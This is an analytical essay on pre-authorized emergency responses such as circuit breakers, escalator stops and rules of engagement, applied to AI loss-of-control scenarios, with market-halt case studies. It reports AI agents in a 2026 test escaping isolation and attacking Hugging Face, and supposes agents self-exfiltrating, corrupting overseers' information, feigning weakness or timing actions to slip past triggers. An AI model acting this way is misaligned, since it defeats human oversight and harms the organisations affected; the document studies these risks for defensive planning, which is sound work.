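# Pre-authorized responses for events too fast for human decision

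## What it means to authorize a response in advance

A pre-authorized response is an action that people approve before an event and that a person or machine carries out when a stated condition is met, without a new decision. For example, US stock exchanges halt trading when share prices fall far enough in one day. Nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down rapidly when conditions inside leave the safe range. A naval commander who cannot reach headquarters already has orders about when to open fire. Patients sign documents specifying which treatments doctors should withhold if the patient later loses the capacity to decide.

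In each case people decide what to do before the event, usually because it would move too fast for them to decide during it. An emergency has a *window*, the time between the first detectable sign of the event and the moment after which acting no longer helps. Some windows are shorter than the time people need to notice a problem, reach one another and agree. If people haven't decided what to do before such a window opens, they are unlikely to decide before it closes. AI systems raise the same difficulty because they can act and react to each other faster than people can follow.

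In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether approval given months earlier still counts as a human decision. She asks whether people can "stand outside of real time" and authorize what an autonomous weapon will do later. Her model is the advance care directive for patients, which dates from the 1970s. A directive carries more legal weight when the patient understood the treatments and discussed them repeatedly with medical staff, and misleading information can undermine it. By the same reasoning, a commander who approves a weapon's future behavior on partial information has not really made a decision, even if they signed the approval. Devitt also warns that decisions near the end of life shift quickly with the patient's condition, and that few conversations are deep enough to cover all the ways an illness can develop. Anyone who writes a response in advance has this problem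 to some degree, because they have to describe a situation they are not yet in.

### The five parts, on an escalator

It helps to split a pre-authorized response into five parts:

- The *trigger* is the observable condition that sets the response off.
- The *action* is what happens then.
- The *authority* is the permission to start the action, and the person, office or machine that holds it.
- The *limits* are the scope of the response (what it may touch) and its expiry (when the permission runs out).
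- The *resume rule* is the condition under which a halted activity may start again, together with who decides that the condition holds.

The red stop button on an escalator has all five parts of a pre-authorized response, though most riders see only three. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) tells riders to press the button immediately if there is an accident. That instruction contains a trigger (an accident), an action (stop the machine) and an authority (whoever is reading).

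Almost anyone may stop an escalator, so the main limit on that authority is the condition for using it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency and set a fine for misuse. A rider still has to judge whether a trapped shoelace is an emergency, but this takes no training. Perez separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from the question of whose knowledge counts. This distinction is useful because what a layperson can see is enough to justify a stop on an escalator but not in a chemical plant. Authority can also be wider on paper than in practice. Washington's transit agency at first left its escalator stop buttons unadvertised because it feared pranksters, so effectively only people who happened to know about the buttons could use them.

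For routine halts, Perez explains, escalators can make a "glide stop", slowing gradually so that riders do not pitch forward. The emergency stop takes effect at once and can itself injure people. Whoever specified the button therefore accepted some risk of falls in exchange for a faster stop, and the rider who presses it does not have to weigh that trade again. Advance authorization in general moves part of the judgment to an earlier, calmer moment and leaves the rest, such as whether this is an emergency, to the person on the spot.

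The button stops only one escalator and doesn't affect the trains. This power has no expiry date, which seems fine because it is so small.

The resume rule in Transport for London's *Rule book 09 escalators and moving walkways* allows Underground staff to restart an escalator after an emergency stop if nobody was injured and someone has inspected the machine. If the escalator has injured someone, staff must leave it exactly where it stopped, put barriers at both ends and post a notice. For a normal restart, staff stand at both ends if there are enough of them, set up barriers, warn anyone who might be in the machine chamber, check that the steps are clear, and watch at least one full revolution before removing the barriers.

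Anyone may stop an escalator, but only staff may restart it, because a needless stop mostly just makes people walk up the stairs, with some risk of a fall, while a careless restart could crush a hand. The rule for restarting is also easy to forget to write down. Perez finds that existing provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect how to restart them.

### Four families and two scales

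People have built pre-authorized responses in many fields, and most of them belong to one of four families.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts or slows an activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The US securities regulator's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, describes a familiar one. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% has the same effect, and a fall of 20% at any hour ends the trading day. Trading stops without anyone having to work out why prices are falling. Power grids and nuclear reactors have circuit breakers too. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that engineers put these mechanisms in place beforehand, they act automatically, and people can reset them quickly.

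*Standing rules of engagement* are permanent orders that set out when military units may use force without asking again. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, one of their purposes is to make commanders' actions reflect national policy when they may be unable to contact their superiors. US units may defend themselves against a hostile act or "hostile intent", the threat of imminent force. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts known to the unit at the time, and the *Handbook* adds that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate.

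A *crisis playbook* is a written plan that assigns decisions and actions for a type of emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and the country's emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. For the first two phases, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes tests for dangerous AI capabilities, thresholds on those tests, and safety measures that developers plan in advance. Much of a playbook prepares people to make a decision, for example by listing who attends the call and which options they can consider. Only the entries that someone may carry out without further approval are pre-authorized responses in the strict sense.

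*Delegated emergency authority* is power given in advance to a named office or person to act without the usual approval. Perez gives the US example of the Clean Air Act, under which the environmental regulator may on its own issue an emergency order lasting up to sixty days where going to court would be impracticable. By contrast, when a federal workplace inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory, the inspector cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order.

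The families differ in whether a machine or a person executes the response and in how much judgment the executor still has to use.

| Response | Who executes it | Judgment left to the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A machine | Almost none; the measurement settles it |
| Escalator button, for comparison | Anyone present | Little: is this an emergency? |
| Crisis playbook | People in assigned roles | Some: which of the planned measures fits |
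| Standing rules of engagement | The commander or unit on the spot | Much: is the threat imminent, and how much force will answer it? |
| Delegated emergency authority | A named official | Most: whether to act at all, and how |

These placements are approximate, because a playbook can be a strict checklist or a loose set of suggestions, and a statute can leave an official little discretion.

Machines can be given a good deal of discretion, although in the table the two scales seem to go together, with machines following fixed rules and people using discretion. The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt adopts, is a system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. People who approve such a system are approving a range of behavior, most of which they will not have pictured in detail, so they are authorizing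 much more than they would with a 15-minute trading halt.

Gruetzemacher thinks the cause of an AI emergency determines which end of the scales suits it. For accidents, such as automated systems that drive each other into a spiral, he recommends circuit breakers, because breaking the link between the systems ends the trouble. An AI system that works against people can adapt to whatever they do, so there he recommends deliberate steps of rising severity, with a higher level of authority approving each one. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies across a region, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But if people have already lost much of their ability to respond, he thinks breakers with extreme thresholds may be useful. That exception matters here because, in such a situation, a decision made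 beforehand may be the only one available.

### Where the AI question comes from

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, with little human input. For example, an agent with access to a file system can delete a file, rather than just describe how to do it as a chatbot would. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It is *loosely controlled* if the people responsible for it cannot reliably monitor or stop it, whether or not its goals are bad. The most extreme case is *loss of control*, which Gruetzemacher, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

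A milder case occurred in July 2026, during an internal test of cyberattack skills at the AI developer OpenAI. Perez recounts that some 1,200 agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. People regained control, but they stopped the intrusion well before anyone could explain it.

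Now suppose there are several such systems, more capable and with different goals. A situation is *multipolar* when several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power and none dominates. Rival systems might direct their efforts against each other. One might expose another's hidden copies, or cut a competitor off from a data center without taking it over. For a while, people might then be able to retake machines, passwords or power supplies that they could not have retaken from a single dominant system. If the contest ran at machine speed, however, this chance might be over before the relevant officials had joined a call, which is why we should ask whether they could approve the response beforehand.

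All of this is conjecture, and there are reasons to be cautious about the premise. The agents in the July incident cooperated, despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, though they all came from one developer, so this is fairly weak evidence of how rivals from different owners would behave. Fast competition between AI systems could plausibly be both an opportunity and a disaster, and it may do people more harm than good. Gruetzemacher lists it as one of the ways to lose control by accident, with automated rivals draining energy supplies or financial liquidity before anyone can step in.

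### Stopping a loss and seizing a gain

Most existing responses are for windows in which people can only prevent or limit a loss. Gruetzemacher describes an AI version, the "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has gained independence but has not yet built spare infrastructure, so it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Cutting the system off during this phase may stop it, but the same action achieves much less afterwards.

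An *opening* is a window in which people could gain something they do not currently have, such as a chance to regain control of systems. In practice, an opening can be hard to distinguish from a threatened loss. Military law has a loosely similar division between self-defense and force used to accomplish a mission, though the *Handbook* notes that the line is not always clear. Political or legal concerns may restrict the use of force for a mission, but these restrictions do not limit a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. States have found it easier to give standing permission to avert a loss than to pursue an aim.

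Openings among AI systems seem harder to specify for several reasons, beginning with the trigger. A loss usually shows up as a departure from normal, which people can recognize because they have records such as decades of share prices. An opening would show up as weakness among systems that people already fail to control, and nobody has a record of what that looks like. The evidence might also be false. Perez points out that a capable agent can corrupt the information people use to decide whether to stop it. Such an agent might also feign weakness to provoke an attempt against it.

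Retaking control is also harder than stopping a system. A stop has a result people understand, like a motionless escalator or a closed market. Retaking control requires a list of targets, an order for taking them, and a way to hold them afterwards. It also has to benefit a particular party, which complicates authorization. Two governments that would readily agree to a joint shutdown may refuse a plan that leaves one of them holding the other's data centers.

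After a trading halt, the resume rule returns things to how they were, but with an opening, that earlier state is what people were trying to leave. Gruetzemacher warns that if people relax containment of a hostile AI system before they have eliminated the threat, they return to the position they were in before containment. So instead of a resume rule, the response would need a date or condition on which the emergency powers lapse, and a named body to take over whatever control people have won back.

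## Working out whether advance authorization would help

Approving a response in advance often saves only the time people would have spent deciding. So before drafting a trigger or an expiry date, it makes sense to check whether deciding is the slow part, and whether the alarm is reliable enough to act on without checking it first.

### The time test

A response works only if four steps fit inside the window:

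detection + assessment + decision + execution < window

Detection is the time before a person or instrument notices the first sign. Assessment is the time spent working out what is happening and why. Decision is the time it takes to reach the people with authority, explain the problem and get an answer. Execution is the time from then until the action takes effect. Advance authorization removes the decision step. It also removes some of the assessment if an instrument reading alone triggers the action.

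In one hypothetical emergency, an AI agent at a software company starts copying confidential files to an outside server and will finish in 40 minutes. In another, an agent that runs a water utility's pumps starts changing their settings, and the damage becomes permanent after six hours.

| Step | Copied files | Water pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 minutes | 5 hours |
| Assessment | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
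| Decision | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| Execution | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total | 62 minutes | 10 hours |
| Total without the decision | 17 minutes | 9 hours |
| Window | 40 minutes | 6 hours |

The software company misses its window because the engineer on call spends 45 minutes trying to reach an executive who is allowed to cut the outside connection. If the executives had given the engineer that permission beforehand, the response would take 17 minutes, with 23 to spare. That leaves time for an analyst to look first, which will prevent many needless disconnections, so the company doesn't need to let a machine cut the connection whenever outgoing traffic passes a set level.

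The utility has a window nine times as long but still responds too late. The first odd pressure reading sits in a log for five hours before staff read it, and technicians then have to drive to the pumps and reset them by hand. Even if the utility skipped the assessment and the decision, detection and execution would take seven hours, which is longer than the window. It should spend its money on an alarm for the log and a remote switch for the pumps.

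Attribution can also be the slow step. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, standing permission for OpenAI to shut down its own agents would have helped little until OpenAI had traced the attack to them.

The estimates for this test should assume bad conditions. An executive who answers within five minutes on a Tuesday afternoon might take three hours on a holiday, and an agent could plausibly choose to act on the holiday.

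### The error test

Suppose an alarm has gone off, and p is the probability that it is true. Let C be the cost of a false trigger, and L the loss from failing to act on a real event. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

This assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, L/2 should replace L.

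The hardest quantity to estimate is p, which people tend to overestimate when the event is rare. Suppose a real event happens once in ten years and a monitoring system checks for it every hour. The system catches 99% of real events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. Ten years contain about 87,600 hours, so the system produces about 88 false alarms for every true one. Any given alarm has only about a 1.1% chance of being true, and automatic action is worthwhile only if L is more than about 88 times C. The operators would also see a false alarm roughly every six weeks, and would probably switch the system off well before the real event.

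Fast events make this worse. An hourly check is no use if the window is ten minutes, and checking every minute at the same error rate produces sixty times as many false alarms. So the speed that makes advance authorization attractive also makes the alarm harder to trust. (In practice false alarms on neighboring checks tend to cluster, so sixty is an upper estimate.)

A second signal helps greatly if it is independent of the first. The figures in the table apply when the second signal has the same error rates as the first and the response fires only when both agree.

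| Trigger | False alarms in ten years | Chance that an alarm is true | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, checked hourly | 88 | 1.1% | 88 × C |
| One signal, checked every minute | 5,256 | 0.02% | 5,300 × C |
| Two independent signals, hourly | 0.09 | 92% | 0.09 × C |
| Two signals, hourly, the second repeating a tenth of the first's false alarms | 9 | 10% | 9 × C |

Requiring a second signal means the response misses about 2% of real events rather than 1%, which seems a small drawback relative to the benefit. But nearly all of that benefit depends on the signals being independent. Two sensors that share a power supply or a software library may fail together, and in the last row of the table, a fairly modest overlap eliminates most of the gain. An AI system that can tamper with one signal might be able to tamper with both, in which case the calculation is of little use.

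A person can serve as the second signal. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the 88 false ones take only about fifteen hours of work over ten years, so people should check alarms whenever the time test shows they have time to do so. Their attention may lapse, though, since someone who has dismissed 87 alarms will expect to dismiss the next one.

The other way to pass the test is to lower C. If a false shutdown costs $10 million, automatic action is justified only when the potential loss is at least about $880 million. With a 15-minute pause that costs $100,000, that threshold falls to about $8.8 million. The five-second halt in US stock-index futures during the crash of May 2010 was a cheap, reversible action of this kind. A pause can also give people time to assess and decide, so a response that fails the time test may become usable. This works only if the loss stops growing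 during the pause, as it would with the copied files.

For events that have never happened, nobody knows the base rate (how often real ones occur). An operator can instead calculate how frequent real events would have to be for the alarm to be worth acting on. If missing a real event is a thousand times as bad as a false trigger, the hourly alarm is worth acting on as long as real events come at least once every 113 years or so. People who can't agree on a forecast may still agree on whether real events are more or less frequent than that. The false-alarm rate is easier to learn, because an operator can run the alarm for a few months without connecting it to anything. The 99% detection rate is mostly guesswork until a real event or a good rehearsal tests it.

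### When other people anticipate the decision

Both tests assume the emergency will happen regardless of the plan. That's reasonable for a lightning strike, but companies, traders and perhaps AI systems will adjust their behavior to what they expect the authorities to do. In that case, a decision made during the emergency can turn out badly even with plenty of time to make it.

The standard argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each of the government's decisions was the best one available at the time, but a government bound by a law against building on the plain would have done better.

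Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*: the plan that is best beforehand is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In the two-period version of the model, people act first (call their action x₁) and the government then chooses a policy π₂ to maximize a measure of social welfare S. A government that decides late takes x₁ as given. But x₁ depended on what people expected π₂ to be, so the late decision leaves out

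(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)

where the second factor includes any indirect effects through people's later actions. If either factor is zero, deciding late does no harm. Otherwise it generally does, and the government need not be shortsighted or badly informed for this to happen. Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that is free to choose is tempted to spring a surprise, people come to expect it, and the country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment.

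Suppose a regulator intends to switch off any AI service that behaves dangerously. Once hospitals depend on a service, switching it off may do more harm than leaving it on for another week, and a company that foresees this has a reason to get into hospitals quickly. If the shutdown were automatic and the regulator couldn't waive it, hospitals would have a reason to keep a backup. The rule could be worth having even if it is never triggered, because the benefit here comes from changing behavior beforehand.

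For this to work, people have to believe the rule will be followed. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and procedures that make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggest, for example, that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies is awkward for pre-authorized responses, which are meant for emergencies. If an official can suspend the response during the crisis it was written for, anyone who expects the official to do so will behave as if there were no rule.

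A fixed rule isn't always the best answer to an opponent, either, because an opponent who knows the exact trigger can stay just below it. Kydland and Prescott observe in a footnote that the best policy in some games includes some randomness, whereas a predictable policy is always good enough against nature.

### How much to leave open

Committing in advance can prevent the person on the spot from using information that the drafters may not have had. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyzes this trade-off for a saver who expects to be tempted to overspend, but who also expects to learn things later that should affect the decision, such as how badly they need the money. The trade-off exists only because the need is private information. If an outsider could verify it, the saver could sign a contract that allowed extra spending in exactly those cases, and would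 lose nothing by committing.

This suggests that an emergency plan should base its trigger on facts that an instrument or an outsider can verify, and give the people present discretion over whatever only they will be able to see.

How much discretion they should get depends on how far their wishes at the time are likely to differ from the plan. In the simplest version of the model, the need is either low or high, and the tempted person gives the future only a fraction β of the weight it had in the original plan. If β is close enough to 1, the person can safely choose between the two planned amounts. As β falls, the amounts have to be adjusted to allow for some of the temptation, and once β is below the ratio of the low need to the high need, it is best to remove the choice. If the needs are 0.8 and 1.2, that ratio is two-thirds. Amador and colleagues find that with many possible levels of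 need, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under some conditions on how likely the various needs are, that minimum is the only restriction required, and the person can save any amount above it.

For an operator reluctant to stop a profitable AI system, the equivalent would be a minimum response. When the alarm sounds, the operator would have to at least pause the system, and could shut it down entirely. The comparison is loose because the saver in the model is always biased in the same direction, while a frightened official may do too much rather than too little, in which case a maximum response is needed too.

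Many real limits of this kind have an escape clause, which lets someone exceed the limit if they can show good reason. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that a limit with an escape clause is the best arrangement when checking the reason takes few enough resources. They describe how Germany tightened the clause in its budget rule in 2010. Before then, the government could exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, it has been able to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside its control and has a major effect on its finances, and parliament has to approve both the exception and a plan to pay down the excess.

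The main drawback of checking in a fast emergency is the time it takes. An engineer who may disconnect one data center without approval but needs approval for a second still has to make phone calls, so an escape clause like this helps only if there is time for them. If there isn't, the drafters have to choose between setting a higher limit and accepting a response that will sometimes be too small.

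Legal scholars discuss a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is settled beforehand, while much of a standard's content is settled afterwards, when a court or an official decides what it meant in a particular case. The 7% fall in share prices that halts US trading is a rule, and the ban on stopping a London escalator except in an emergency is closer to a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires.

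Drafting a detailed rule in advance can be worthwhile even for a rare emergency, because it saves time during the emergency itself. If responders have one hour to act and a standard takes two hours to interpret, the standard is useless, however little work it took to write. Total hours of labor alone would seem to favor the standard, since the rule might take a thousand hours to draft and save only two hours of interpretation once a decade.

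Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Some of the errors people often complain about, where a rule covers cases it shouldn't or misses cases it should cover, come from the rule being simple rather than from its being written early. A trigger that fires on heavy outgoing traffic will also fire during the weekly backup. The drafters can add an exception for the backup without slowing the response, but an agent that learns of the exception may wait until backup night to copy data.

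## Setting the trigger: what stock market halts show

Stock exchanges publish the fall in prices that will stop trading, so every investor can see a halt coming. They have used automatic halts since 1988, often enough for economists to study how prices behave as they near a threshold and after trading resumes. Exchanges have also chosen some bad thresholds, and those cases are useful to anyone setting a trigger for something else.

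### How the halts work

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 20%. A presidential commission recommended automatic trading halts, and US exchanges introduced them the following year. The halts were meant to give people time. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that brokers could use it to contact clients, take new instructions and collect more collateral from those who had borrowed to buy shares. The paper also gives a reason to doubt their effectiveness, since France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses.

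The current US rules have thresholds at 7%, 13% and 20%, and Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that only the first has ever been triggered. US exchanges also put a price band around each share, a set percentage above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

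South Korea's thresholds for halting trading are falls of 8%, 15% and 20% in its main share index, the KOSPI. NewsTomato's *Circuit Breaker Triggered as KOSPI Plunges 8%* (2026) explains that the index must stay beyond a threshold for one minute, so a momentary dip doesn't stop the market. The first halt lasts 20 minutes. The exchange then collects orders for another ten minutes and fills them all at a single price.

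Korea also has a milder halt called a *sidecar*, which stops only program trading, in which computers send bulk orders for many shares at once. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026), it is triggered when KOSPI 200 futures (contracts on the future value of a share index) move 5% and stay there for a minute. Program orders in that direction then stop for five minutes, while trading by individual investors and in the futures market continues. On the KOSDAQ, Korea's second market, the sidecar requires both a 6% move in futures and a 3% move in the index itself. These two signals are closely linked because the futures price follows the index.

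The table compares these rules with two that failed.

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Trading ends for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7.1%), one hour | No separate threshold |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| US, current | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |
| South Korea, current | 8%, 20 minutes plus auction | 15% | 20% |

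### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered in just over half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to supply 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The E-mini fell more than 5% in the roughly four and a half minutes before 2:45:27, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds.

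At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the program kept selling for several more minutes.

The exchange's software paused trading because it detected that waiting orders were about to set each other off and push the price beyond a set range, not because of the size of the day's fall. It seems reasonable to credit the pause with breaking that chain, since prices turned exactly when it happened. But this is a single case with nothing to compare it to, and buyers might have returned anyway once the contracts were cheap enough.

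The pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices looked abnormal. This was sensible for each firm, but together the stops removed the buyers. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, and some shares sold for a cent.

Differences between exchanges probably made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed electronic trading in a share after a sharp move, while competing exchanges did not, so orders could reach exchanges with hardly any buyers. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because its lowest threshold was then 10% and the Dow fell by about 9% at most. Regulators afterwards had all US exchanges adopt the same pauses for individual shares, which the price bands later replaced.

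### Thresholds too close together

The first US market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997. Chen, Petukhov and Wang recount in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017) that the Dow's fall reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading for half an hour. Prices fell rapidly after trading resumed at 3:06 and reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30. That required a one-hour halt, and because less than an hour of trading was left, the market closed for the day. Prices stabilized the next day. US regulators later replaced points with percentages and set the thresholds much further apart.

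A trigger set at a fixed number of points also has the drawback of becoming easier to set off as the index rises. If the Dow had doubled after 1997 and the rule had stayed the same, a fall of only about 2.3% would have stopped trading.

China introduced its own breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. It halted trading for 15 minutes at 5% and closed the market at 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the market fell to the first threshold and then reached the second just seven minutes after reopening. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

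Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilize the market, made prices slower to reflect the news, and increased volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not fully apply to markets where professionals do most of the trading. But the US market behaved similarly in 1997, with nearly the same thresholds. In both countries, investors knew after the first halt that another fall of two or three percentage points would stop trading until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell before that happened.

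### The magnet effect

As prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, the prospect of a halt makes people sell, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Chen and his coauthors built a model to work out when this should happen. Their market contains two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast a company's earnings will grow. The relatively optimistic ones borrow money to buy more shares. If S₀ is the opening price, the market closes as soon as the price falls below

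(1 − α) × S₀

where α is the permitted fall, for example 0.07.

Optimists can sell on bad news while the market is open but not once it closes, and anyone who holds shares with borrowed money might be ruined before it reopens. So optimists hold no shares on credit when the market closes, and the price has to drop until pessimists are willing to hold the rest. The price then depends entirely on what the pessimists think, even if they own very little of the total wealth. Optimists can foresee this, so they start selling as the price nears the threshold for a halt, which pushes it down further.

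The effect is negligible far from the threshold, generally grows as the price gets closer, and disappears at the very end, when the market would reach the threshold with or without a breaker. It is stronger when pessimists own a small share of the wealth, because the ordinary price is then further above what they would pay. A tighter threshold reduces the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest price and makes very large gaps rarer, but it makes medium-sized gaps more common and can increase volatility within the day.

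The model is little help in judging whether halts are worthwhile overall, because it leaves out the problems they are meant to solve, such as panic, faulty software and mistaken orders. In its basic version, the market also stays shut until the end of the day, which makes being locked in much worse than it would be for 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues present the model as a way to measure the downsides of halts, and others can add the benefits to it.

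*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the later version, adds evidence from real trades. According to Vereckey, the researchers used individual E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020 to calculate how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp downward moves became more likely than upward ones. Some of this would presumably happen without any threshold, because a market that has already fallen 5% tends to be volatile. But volatility rises faster and faster as the distance approaches zero, which is better evidence for a magnet effect. Apart from March 2020, however, the US market rarely came close to a halt in those years, so much of the evidence near the threshold must come from a single crisis.

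Two automatic rules can also strengthen each other's pull. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of stocks that hit their own upper price limits while the overall market was collapsing. The pull towards those limits grew as a market-wide halt became more likely. On one measure, it was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Buyers may have hurried to trade before either rule could stop them.

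Other evidence favors halts. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, find that suspending a single share may not improve later trading in that share, but that in falling markets it helps keep trouble from spreading to other shares. Someone who studied only the halted share could therefore conclude that halts are useless. The magnet studies leave out much of this benefit. However, Brugler and Linton's result concerns single shares and might not hold when trading in all shares stops at once.

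The dispute matters most for March 2020, when US exchanges halted the whole market four times in ten days after doing so on only one day in the previous three decades. Hui Chen, the MIT finance professor who led the research, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. On that account, all four would count as false triggers if the breaker is meant for a market that has stopped working, but as successes if it is meant to give investors time to absorb terrible news. The rule's only stated condition is a 7% fall, which doesn't settle which purpose was intended.

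### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has since provided a much larger set of cases. By 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange had halted the KOSPI eleven times that year and seventeen times in its history, according to Segye Ilbo's *KOSPI Circuit Breaker on 8% Plunge*. All the earlier years together had therefore produced only six halts. (English-language reports from the Yonhap news agency give ten for 2026. They had already called the halt of 13 July the seventh when The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) gave the same number to the halt of 28 July, which Korean reports count as the eighth.)

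On 28 July the exchange stopped trading at 10:13 a.m., with the KOSPI down 8.02%. After trading resumed, the index fell as far as 11.29% below the previous day's close and ended the day down 10.84%, according to Seoul Shinmun's *KOSPI Falls Below 6,000 During Trading* (2026). The next day the exchange halted trading at 12:32 p.m., with the index down 8.015%, according to NewsTomato's *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Halted Together Again* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *KOSPI Plunges for a Second Day* (2026) reports that the index then fell to 12.63% below the previous close before recovering to finish 5.98% down.

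The trigger reading was almost exactly the same on both days, but the two events seem to have been different. On 28 July prices stayed low, which suggests that investors were mostly reacting to news. On 29 July anyone who sold at the bottom, after a 20-minute pause for reflection, gave up shares that were worth about 7.6% more by the close. A further fall after a halt does not prove that the halt failed, because nobody can observe what would have happened on either day without one. It does show that 20 minutes wasn't enough to prevent some badly timed selling.

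On other days investors had already had plenty of time to think before the halt. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the exchange halted trading shortly after the opening on Monday 8 June because of losses on Wall Street the week before. Korean investors had had the weekend to consider those losses. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the 6 November halt came about three minutes after the opening, following an overnight fall in US technology shares, and that the exchange had to apply the sidecar soon after trading resumed. Investors had already had all night to consider that fall, so another 20 minutes can't have helped much.

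Trading halted at 12:38 p.m. on 15 October, three and a half hours after a sidecar at 9:08. The KOSPI closed down 7.57%, a slightly smaller fall than the one that had stopped trading, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which repeats another outlet's figure. The exchange also halted the KOSDAQ that day. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that the KOSDAQ rebounded by more than 5% the next afternoon, fast enough to trigger the sidecar on buying.

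Sidecars became routine. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counts 49 on the KOSPI by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* notes that at least one of the two markets had a sidecar on ten consecutive trading days in July. Critics told The Korea Times that traders hurry to place orders as the threshold approaches, and that unfilled orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, saw no failure in the mechanism and considered the July fall an inevitable correction after overheating.

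Im adds that the sidecar cannot distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and share prices or the effect of one large trade. This is the usual weakness of a *symptom-based trigger*, which responds to a measurable sign regardless of its cause. Such a trigger is fast, and a five-minute pause on one type of order disrupts trading so little that many false triggers may be tolerable. By July, though, the sidecar was often firing shortly before a full halt, so it was not stopping the market's fall on the days when that mattered most.

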